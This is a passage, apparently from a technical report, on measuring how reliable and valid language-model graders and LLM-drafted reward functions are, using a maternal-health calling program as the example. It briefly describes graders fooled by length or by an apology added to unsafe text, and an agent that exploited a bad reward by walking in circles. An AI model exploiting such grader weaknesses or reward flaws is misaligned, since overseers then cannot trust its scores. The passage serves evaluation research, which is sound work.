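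Graders can share errors in the same way. A single grader is often very consistent. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion, individual verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time. Different graders agree less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*,

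$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54% of the verdicts.

High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarized. The models matched the human verdicts 70% to 74% of the time. If two such models made their errors independently, they would agree on about 60% of the summaries, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. They evidently responded to the same features of the text, whether or not those features showed that a summary was supported. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since two people agreed only 73% of the time, about as often as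 a model agreed with a person.

Comparing graders can reveal a bad one, because if two graders often disagree, at least one of them is making mistakes. But two graders can agree and still both be measuring the wrong thing.

### Whether the grades are valid

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that developers adopted model graders before anyone had established their validity. Using the seven kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach describe, they find that the case for these graders rests mostly on correlation with human ratings. Those ratings are often a poor standard. In SummEval, a common test of graders, people rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5, viewing five at a time. Later studies compared those ratings with scores from models that judged one or two summaries at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study gave the model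 no definition of fluency.

A grade for one quality should also not depend on another, and the evidence on this is worse. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which models let fluency affect their grades for relevance, used their own definition of a criterion instead of the written one, and gave longer answers higher grades. In one study, adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety grader to classify it as harmless. Models also tend to give higher grades to answers from their own model family. This is a particular risk with rubrics, because related models may write the reference answer, draft the criteria and do the grading. A grader's explanation offers little protection, because it can sound plausible without being the real basis for the grade.

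More recent results answer some of these objections. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash graded chemistry students' answers using rubrics that teaching assistants had applied to the same answers. It agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. GPT-4 had reached 70.9% in earlier work. Gemini 3 Flash also showed no obvious bias toward Google's research tool. It scored that tool above OpenAI's, but by a smaller margin than Claude did.

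Gunjal and colleagues tested whether graders use the written criteria by having them score pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Every grader chose the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest models improved most. This suggests that graders don't ignore the rubric, although deliberate damage is probably easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

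Other results support the critics. Claude and Gemini ranked the three research tools in the same order, but only Claude's scores showed a statistically significant difference between the top two. An earlier evaluation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 had narrowly put those two in the opposite order. The scores also depended heavily on the grader. For the same reports and rubric, OpenAI's tool scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.77 with Gemini. Inflated scores harm training only when the grader inflates some kinds of answer more than others, because training depends only on differences between answers to the same question.

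Validity also varies between criteria, which a single accuracy figure for a grader hides. Claude and Gemini disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that involved critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Rao and Callison-Burch also built a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. Gemini 3 Flash judged factual accuracy correctly in 87% of them but recognized only 14% of the responses labeled as too long. Training a model with that grader would do little to make its responses brief, even if the rubric included brevity as a criterion.

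A general-purpose model may not be the best grader for a given criterion. Gehrmann points out that reward models and *evaluation metrics*, the programs researchers use to score translations and summaries, do nearly the same job, yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. He tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on hard comparisons meant for reward models. It chose the better Chinese translation of English text 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In the test with summaries, a model trained on human verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with them, while no general-purpose model exceeded 0.50. A small model trained on graded chemistry answers also outscored Gemini 3 Flash, reaching 86.8%. Specialized graders need human verdicts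 to learn from and may copy the raters' habits along with their judgment. But a rubric can use different graders for different criteria. Code can count the words in an answer, and a model trained on nurses' verdicts could decide whether the answer sends the woman to a hospital.

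## Estimating the error in a drafted objective

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, so a designer can ask for the same objective many times and see how much the drafts differ. Psychologists check a test similarly, by giving it twice. The differences reveal errors that vary between drafts, but not errors that every draft shares.

### True values, random error and shared error

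Classical test theory, the approach that *Measurement* uses to introduce reliability, splits every observed score X into a true value T and a random error E that averages zero:

$$X = T + E$$

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two variances add up, and reliability, the true values' share of the total, becomes

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

For a drafted objective, X is the total reward that one draft gives to one trajectory, such as a simulated season of ARMMAN's calls. If T and E each have a variance of 50 across trajectories, the reliability of one draft is 0.5. Averaging four drafts with independent errors cuts the error variance to 50 / 4 = 12.5 and raises the reliability to 0.8.

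Averaging doesn't remove systematic error. If every draft leaves out women with no income, so does the average of a thousand drafts. The model has no separate term for this mistake, because T is just the value that the average would approach after endless repetition. It is more accurate to write

$$T = V + B$$

where V is the value the trajectory has under the intended priority and B is the error that all the drafts share. Reliability counts B as part of the true value, so a shared mistake can even raise it.

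### Sixty drafts of one priority

A designer can find the sources of random error by varying the wording and the model, and by sampling each combination several times. Staff first write five wordings of a defined priority that they agree mean the same thing. Three language models then each draft four reward functions from each wording, which gives 60 drafts, and every draft scores the same 100 trajectories.

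Because the overall scale of a reward function is arbitrary, the designer rescales each draft's 100 scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer then correlates the scores of every pair of drafts (1,770 pairs), groups the pairs by what the two drafts have in common, and averages the correlations in each group. The invented numbers below illustrate three possible results.

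| What the two drafts share | Wording matters most | Model matters most | Chance matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Wording only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Model only | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Subtracting correlations gives the share of variance from each source. In the "wording" column, drafts that share nothing correlate at 0.50, so half the variance is common to all drafts. Drafts that share only a wording correlate at 0.80, so wording accounts for another 30%. Drafts that share only a model correlate at 0.55, so the model accounts for 5%. Drafts that share both correlate at 0.90, so chance accounts for 10%. The last 5% comes from particular combinations of wording and model.

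This is a simple case of *generalizability theory*, which replaces the single error term of classical theory with a separate term for each source of error (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the theory to work out whether an audit of chatbots needs more repetitions, more models or both. Repetition matters because a study with one run per combination can't separate the noise of a run from the effect of the combination (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

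For an average over n_W wordings and n_M models, with n drafts in total, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_W^2}{n_W} + \dfrac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M} + \dfrac{\sigma_{WM}^2}{n_W n_M} + \dfrac{\sigma_D^2}{n}}$$

where the error terms stand for wording, model, their combination and the draw. With the invented numbers, it gives these results:

| Drafts in the average | Wording matters most | Model matters most | Chance matters most |
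|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three draws, same wording and model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Three wordings, one model | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| One wording, three models | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All 60 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Three draws from the same wording and model are never the best choice, because every new wording or model also brings a new draw.

If the drafts differ mostly by chance, the designer can average more of them. The average of several reward functions is also a reward function, so the designer can train a policy on it. If they differ mostly because of wording, the wordings probably don't mean the same thing, and staff should look at where the drafts disagree and amend the definition. Averaging is a poor remedy here, because combining a draft that favors one income bracket with a draft that favors three produces a compromise nobody chose. If they differ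 mostly because of the model, one model may be right and the others wrong, so the designer should compare each model's drafts with staff judgments before averaging across models.

The choice of trajectories can distort all of these figures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and error-free verdicts. In a simulation with the grader's error rate fixed at its measured 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Likewise, almost any two drafts will agree about a season in which every mother listens and a season in which none does. The 100 trajectories should resemble the outcomes ARMMAN would realistically have to choose between.

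The number of drafts can also be misleading, because 60 drafts may contain far fewer than 60 different ideas. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) describes two of Eureka's drafts for a running robot that used the same formula and differed only in the name of the main term, which was "forward_velocity_reward" in one and "velocity_reward" in the other. Three models are also a small sample for predicting what a fourth would write.

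### How error weakens a correlation

Suppose staff rate the 100 trajectories and the designer correlates their ratings with a draft's scores. Random error widens the spread of both sets of numbers without adding anything they have in common, so the correlation comes out too low:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.8, the draft's reliability is 0.7 and the staff ratings' reliability is 0.9, the designer will see about

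$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.63$$

Dividing 0.63 by the square root recovers the 0.8, but that figure describes a hypothetical average of infinitely many drafts. The policy will train on this one draft, including its errors, so the designer should judge it by correcting only for the error in the staff ratings. That gives 0.8 × √0.7, or about 0.67.

The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If staff rate the trajectories using the same faulty income records that the draft uses, the same errors will appear in both sets, and the observed correlation may be too high.

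### How much drafts vary in practice

Published experiments cover parts of the 60-draft design. For most of their targets, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report scores averaged over three complete reruns with the same description and model, so the spread between reruns measures random variation. With the most detailed description, direct prompting averaged 0.21 on the insulin health-risk reward and 0.17 on the harder traffic reward, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The standard errors were 0.17 and 0.01, which imply standard deviations between runs of about 0.29 and 0.02. Asking again might well produce a better insulin reward. The traffic attempts were all about equally bad, which suggests a systematic error that more drafts wouldn't fix. Three runs allow only a rough estimate of spread, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

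Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five simulated control tasks. On all five, both systems averaged worse results than the simulator's default reward. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on three. The drafting model was small (GPT-4.1 nano), and the best of ten runs is always partly due to luck, but a single run of either system would probably have produced a reward worse than the default.

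Results can vary because of the training as well as the draft. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training policies on five drafts from Claude Haiku 4.5, each with the same five random seeds. In DoorKey, a game where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the choice of draft accounted for 96% of the variance in success. One bad draft from the same project gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it. The draft's share was 50% in a harder game called KeyCorridor, 19% for a robot arm and 7% for a hopping robot. The 95% intervals are wide, from 66% to 100% for DoorKey and from 0% to 63% for the hopping robot, so only the DoorKey result is clear. If the draft's share really is small, the designer should repeat the training before asking for more drafts.

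Wang and colleagues also gave three models the same instructions. The table shows each model's average success rate over ten drafts, with the standard deviation.

| Drafting model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% ± 42 | 52% ± 44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% ± 28 | 84% ± 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% ± 2 | 63% ± 40 |

The choice of model seems to matter, but on KeyCorridor two drafts from the same model could easily differ by more than the 32 points between the best and worst averages. Small changes to the information in the prompt may matter too. When Wang and colleagues removed the written descriptions of game events from both the prompt and the data available to the reward, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 55% to 87%. This rise could also be chance, since each version had five runs and the standard deviation with the descriptions was 41 points.

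The clearest evidence on wording comes from models that grade robots directly instead of writing a formula. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed such models recordings of 2,390 robot trajectories and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. They described each goal in several ways and kept only the wordings that three language models judged to have the same meaning. Two of those three models were also among the graders tested. One grader gave the same attempt a 1 when the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 when it began "After picking radish."

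Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when one wording led to a failing score (1 or 2) and another to a passing score (4 or 5). GPT-5.1's scores were contradictory on 15% of trajectories when only synonyms changed, and on 30% when the wording switched between describing an action and describing its result. A single rewording of the second kind reversed the verdict about 10% of the time. Larger models did not consistently have fewer contradictions. Averaging scores over five more paraphrases reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them.

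Consistent models were not always accurate. With synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5% of trajectories, but its average score was about one point away from the human score on a five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself on 27% of trajectories but was closer to the human scores, with an average error of 0.68. Still, when 11 models each chose the best of 20 attempts at a task, the ones that contradicted themselves less tended to make better choices.

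### The same reward under different training settings

A reward function that works well in one training setup can fail in another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, before language models commonly wrote rewards. They placed an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, where it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger.

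They then changed the discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get, or the learning rate, which sets how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, close to the 0 that unrelated rankings would give. For 107 reward functions written by human experts, the correlations between four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

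Some of this is noise, which weakens correlations, because each score was an average of only ten training runs. But noise doesn't explain the largest differences. One reward function did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99, and the result held over 1,000 further runs. The discount factor also changes which behavior a reward function encourages. A reward nine steps away keeps 91% of its value at 0.99, 13% at 0.8 and 0.2% at 0.5, so an agent with the lowest factor gains little by walking across the grid for food. ARMMAN's planning also discounts later weeks, so a designer should compare drafts at the discount factor the program will actually use. The results come from one simple game, and the correlations in other tasks may be higher.

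### When models are wrong together

The 60-draft study treats whatever the drafts have in common as the true value, but language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

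This pattern also appears outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baseline rates. Agreement was highest among related models and among more accurate ones. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

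Shared errors limit what a panel of models can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors correlate at r, averaging them leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

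Three models with r = 0.77 leave 85% of it, and even infinitely many similar models would leave 77%. Three people with r = 0.2 would leave 47%.

ARMMAN codes "no income" as −1, which is an obvious trap of this kind. If all three models treated it as a missing answer and dropped those women, the 60 drafts would agree perfectly on the mistake. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Such minimums can reject inconsistent drafts, but drafts that share the same mistake would pass easily.

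### Correcting the estimate with human judgments

To detect a shared mistake, ARMMAN needs some judgments from outside the models. Suppose it wants to know how often a drafted objective picks the better of two simulated outcomes. Staff have time to judge 200 pairs. A language model checks the draft's choices on 10,000 pairs and marks 60% of those choices correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct such a figure. Their example of an imperfect grader approves 90% of the answers that people consider right (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 70% of those they consider wrong (its *specificity*). If ARMMAN's grader is like this and the draft is right a fraction θ of the time, the expected approval rate is

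$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.60} = 0.50$$

The draft does no better than chance. With this grader, the raw figure is too high when the draft is right less than 75% of the time and too low when it is right more often than that. The grader also makes real improvements look smaller than they are, just as wrong group labels can shrink the measured gap between groups. If a draft were right 10 percentage points more often, its approval would rise by only 6 points.

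*Prediction-powered inference* uses the staff's judgments more directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the estimate as the model's average over all pairs minus the average gap between the model and the staff on the pairs both judged. If the model approved 120 of the 200 choices and the staff approved 100, the gap is 10 percentage points, and the estimate is again 60% − 10% = 50%.

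The methods differ in precision. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for this example, assuming the 200 pairs are a random sample and the draft was right on 100 of them.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 10,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 60% | ±1 point |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±9 points |
| Staff's 200 judgments alone | 50% | ±7 points |
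| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is wrong by ten times its margin of error. With a grader this poor, correcting by sensitivity and specificity is less precise than using the human judgments alone. Prediction-powered inference is only slightly more precise than using them alone, though a better grader would improve it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they track the human ones. It also sets a minimum of 15 human judgments, because with very few the method can do worse than the human judgments alone.

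Lee and colleagues prefer the less precise correction because it can stay accurate when the share of right answers changes. Suppose the staff's 200 judgments were about an earlier draft that was right 80% of the time. The model would have approved about 78% of that draft's choices, a gap of −2 points. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate that the new draft is right 62% of the time. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%, provided that the model rejects the new draft's mistakes as often as it did the old one's. If the new draft makes a kind of mistake that the model tends to approve, both methods fail, and staff have to judge a fresh sample.

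Both methods also treat the staff's verdicts as correct. Two health workers may disagree about which outcome is better for the poorest mothers, and both may miss a problem that the mothers would notice. If ARMMAN has two people judge some pairs independently, it can at least see how often they disagree. Where they disagree often, the priority may still be unclear, and more judgments from the same staff won't clarify it.

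## Testing whether the objective captures the intent

Sixty drafts can agree closely and still favor the wrong women, so ARMMAN also needs evidence about what a drafted reward measures. Jacobs and Wallach collected seven kinds of evidence for validity from political science, education and psychology. To apply them to a reward function, ARMMAN can look at the value the formula gives to each woman's week of listening, such as the 2.1 or 0.1 in the reference reward for the "absolute lowest earners."

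### Seven kinds of evidence

The table turns each kind of evidence into a test of a draft that is meant to favor the poorest mothers.

| Evidence | Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Show staff 20 women's records with the draft's values | A woman with no income ranks with the richest |
| Content | Does the formula contain what the defined priority contains, and nothing else? | Check each term against the written definition | Debts are missing, or place of registration appears |
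| Convergent | Do the values agree with a trusted measure of poverty? | Survey the possessions and debts of 200 households | The correlation is weak |
| Discriminant | Do the values follow something other than poverty? | Correlate them with age, language and schooling | They follow language more closely than poverty does |
| Predictive | Do they predict things that poverty affects but the formula leaves out? | Ask who missed a clinic visit because of the cost | High-value women missed no more visits than others |
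| Hypothesis | Do they reproduce what researchers already know about poverty? | Check whether high-value women have worse health | The relationship disappears or reverses |
| Consequential | What happens when ARMMAN uses the reward? | Run a small pilot and track every group | The poorest gain nothing, or women start to understate their income |

Face validity is subjective, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a minimum requirement. Content validity depends on the formula's structure as well as its variables. A formula whose value falls from 2.1 to 0.1 when income passes 10,000 rupees has the wrong structure if staff think of need as declining gradually as income rises.

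Agreement with another measure helps only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS counts arrests instead of crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same. Similarly, a draft that uses household income could agree with a government list of poor households because neither accounts for how many people share the income.

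To test discriminant validity, ARMMAN needs a rough idea of how strong each correlation should be. Poor women tend to have less schooling, so a correlation of zero between schooling and the draft's values would be as suspicious as a perfect one. Predictive validity differs from accuracy in the usual machine learning sense. The hospital algorithm predicted costs well, but patients with the same score differed in how ill they were.

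*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) applied this framework to a score for how strongly a search engine's results support gender stereotypes. It tested the score on synthetic and real document collections, and compared the search queries rated most gendered with stereotypes that psychologists had studied. ARMMAN's staff could also invent test cases, such as 30 women whose ranking they agree on (for example, a widow with no income and four children above a shopkeeper with two), and check whether the draft ranks them the same way.

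### Several traits, several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test convergent and discriminant validity together. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even those made by the same method.

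ARMMAN could treat "poorest" and "least schooled" as the traits, and drafted rewards and staff ratings of the same women as the methods. The correlations below are invented.

| | Poorest, draft | Least schooled, draft | Poorest, staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least schooled, draft | 0.65 | | |
| Poorest, staff | **0.45** | 0.25 | |
| Least schooled, staff | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.30 |

Each bold figure is the correlation between two measures of the same trait. The draft for schooling passes because its 0.70 is the highest figure in the table. The draft for poverty fails because it correlates more strongly with staff ratings of schooling (0.50) than with staff ratings of poverty (0.45). The two drafts correlate with each other at 0.65, while the two staff ratings correlate at only 0.30. The language model has probably used illiteracy as a sign of poverty, so its two formulas favor many of the same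 women.

A correlation of 0.45 between the draft and the staff might have looked acceptable by itself. The mix-up is also realistic. In one test sentence, Behari and colleagues ask for a slight preference for "impoverished younger mothers" and tell the model to use age and education. Their reference reward for that sentence includes illiteracy but not income.

### Women without their own phones

Two of Behari and colleagues' other requests produced a strange pattern. One favors women "who do not own their own phone," and the other favors women with "technical challenges in reaching the phone." Both have the same reference reward, which gives extra weight to women who use a husband's or a family phone. The drafts seldom used those features but still did well on outcomes:

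| | Don't own their own phone | Technical challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of features, refined drafts | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Outcome score, existing reward | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Outcome score, first drafts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Outcome score, refined drafts | 0.97 | 0.92 |

For the first request, refined drafts recovered an average of 17% of the reference features. There were two such features, so each draft recovered 0%, 50% or 100% of them, and an average of 17% means that between 66% and 83% of the drafts included neither. If those drafts had ignored phone ownership and scored 0.50, like the existing reward, the average score across all drafts would have been at most about 0.67, even if the others had scored perfectly. The actual average was 0.97.

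**Correlated substitutes.** Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found other features that go together with the intended ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women lack their own phone, and that each of 100 calls adds one week of listening by the woman who gets it. A draft favors 100 women who can't read, and 90 of them also lack a phone. Under the reference reward, its calls are worth 90 × 2.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 190. Calls to the 100 women without phones are worth 210, and random calls are worth 30. The draft's outcome score is

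$$\frac{190 - 30}{210 - 30} = 0.89$$

although its precision and recall are both zero.

The feature list also suggests an explanation that Behari and colleagues don't mention, which is that two formulas can favor the same women while using different features. The list has three entries for the phone's owner: the woman, her husband, or her family. In the printed simulation results, the three groups' shares of listening add up to 100%, so each woman apparently has exactly one of these entries. A formula that favors women who are "not the phone's owner" then favors the same women as one that favors "husband or family." But it uses a different entry in the list, so its precision and recall against the second formula are zero.

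This is an inference, and none of the printed drafts has this form. It fits the first request well, because "do not own their own phone" is easy to write as "not the owner," and the model usually chose features accurately when a sentence nearly named an entry. It fits the second request less well. All four drafts that Behari and colleagues print for that request include a husband's or family phone, and their precision is between 0.25 and 0.40. These four are unusual, since the average precision is only 0.06. If the other drafts that used either phone feature had similar precision, about four drafts in five used neither.

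The outcome score might also be high for almost any draft, because very different drafts can produce similar outcomes. For the second request, one draft favored women aged 31 to 50 without their own phones, and another mainly favored women under 31. Yet women without their own phones accounted for 65.3% of the listening under the first draft and 66.2% under the second, and no other group's share differed by much more than a percentage point.

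That comparison comes from a single simulated group, and the outcome score subtracts what random calls achieve. If the best possible policy beats random calls by only a little, a difference of one point could matter a lot. The score is also noisy. The existing reward doesn't depend on the request, and the two requests have the same reference, so it should score the same on both. It scores 0.50 and 0.64, a gap about as large as chance would produce.

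The refined drafts scored significantly higher than the existing reward on both requests, which is evidence against complete insensitivity. But the size of the drafts' weights may have contributed to the higher scores, along with which women they favored. A policy that gets only 500 steps of practice per mother might learn differently when the rewards are larger.

### Separating the explanations

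Researchers could test these explanations with the drafts they already have. The simplest test, which needs no training, is to change only the phone owner in a woman's record and recalculate her value. The value will change if the code is equivalent to the reference reward, but not if the formula is built on substitutes.

A slower test is to train policies in a population where the correlation no longer holds. In the invented example, this would be a population where only 10 of the 100 women who can't read lack a phone, the same share as among everyone else. The substitute draft's calls are then worth 30 and its score falls to zero, while equivalent code still scores 1. In the real simulation, the substitute's score would probably fall to about that of the existing reward, because even a policy that ignores the request calls women who respond well.

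The researchers could build this population by sampling women so that phone ownership is equally common among those with and without each substitute feature. Shuffling the phone codes among the women would be easier, but it would also break any connection between owning a phone and responding to calls, so the researchers would be testing a different problem.

A placebo reward could test whether the score is insensitive. It would keep the usual weights of 0.1 and 2 but give the extra weight to a randomly chosen group of women. If it scored near 0.9, the outcome scores would provide little evidence that the drafts favored the right women.

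| If the drafts scored well because of | After a change of phone owner, the woman's value | In the new population, the score | The placebo scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated substitutes | Stays the same | Falls | Low |
| Equivalent code | Changes | Stays high | Low |
| An insensitive score | May do either | Stays high | High |

Several of these causes could operate at once, perhaps with equivalent code in some drafts and substitutes in others. Coincidence could also contribute. Each simulation has 48 women and more than 30 features, so some features will match phone ownership by chance, and the model could choose a draft that works only for those 48 women. A test on new women would show whether this happened. But coincidence can't explain most of the result, because drafts for the first request already scored 0.87 before any revision.

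The difference matters to ARMMAN because it wants to adapt its policies when it enters new regions. Code equivalent to the reference would work equally well there, but a formula that favors women who can't read would stop helping women without phones if the two groups no longer overlapped.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

Training a policy is a slow way to compare two rewards, and the result can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how a good reward can look bad because the training failed, and how a test can miss the mistakes in a bad one. For example, suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The system chooses A, so the reward seems to match the person's preferences. If A becomes unavailable, the system chooses C, the person's least preferred option.

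Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing rankings instead. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* takes pairs of trajectories that a person has compared and checks how the reward function orders each pair:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this score, which ranges from −1 to 1, for Gemini 3's drafts.

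The next example has four simulated seasons of calls, which staff have ranked C, A, B, D from best to worst. Each reward column gives each season's total under that formula, without discounting later weeks.

| Season | Weeks of listening, poorest | Weeks, others | Existing reward | 21 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 150 | 550 | 700 | 370 | 850 |
| A | 200 | 400 | 600 | 460 | 800 |
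| B | 150 | 450 | 600 | 360 | 750 |
| D | 100 | 500 | 600 | 260 | 700 |
| **Coefficient** | | | **0.71** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

The 21 to 1 reward ranks five of the six pairs as the staff do but puts A above C, so its coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The existing reward matches the staff on three pairs and ties the other three, which gives 3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71. The existing reward, which ignores poverty, therefore scores slightly higher than the 21 to 1 reward, which favors the poorest too strongly. The order could easily reverse with a different set of four seasons.

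The coefficient also weights every pair equally. Muslimani and colleagues describe a car whose reward is 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe journey and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. Although this disagreement could lead to someone's death, it counts as only one of six pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

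### Distances between formulas

Other methods compare the reward functions themselves. They have to allow for formulas that look different but have the same effect. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds the term

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. Over a long trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. A designer might add such a term to give a robot earlier feedback as it approaches its goal.

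Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, first converts each reward into a standard form without shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that a distance of zero doesn't require the two formulas to be identical. That is useful for the phone puzzle, because "not the owner" and "husband or family" would have a distance of zero across women who have exactly one phone code.

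The standard form averages over pairs of states drawn independently. If the state includes a woman's age, some pairs will take her from 55 to 20 within a week. Gleave and colleagues consider this coverage an advantage because transitions that are impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a reward learned from data can be inaccurate in situations unlike that data.

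EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If a system follows the best policy for reward B, its loss under reward A is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards and K is larger when the chosen transitions cover the policies' behavior poorly. The bound can be very loose. For one mother with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, K can be as large as 8, and the typical size of the existing reward is about 0.71. A distance of 0.01, which means a correlation of 0.9998, then allows a loss of about 9. No policy could earn more than 10.

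*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that have tighter guarantees and also treat two rewards as equivalent when they have the same average for every state and action. For example, a reward of 1 if a mother listens next week is equivalent to a reward equal to her probability of listening. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC measures loss relative to the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the choice of policy hardly matters.

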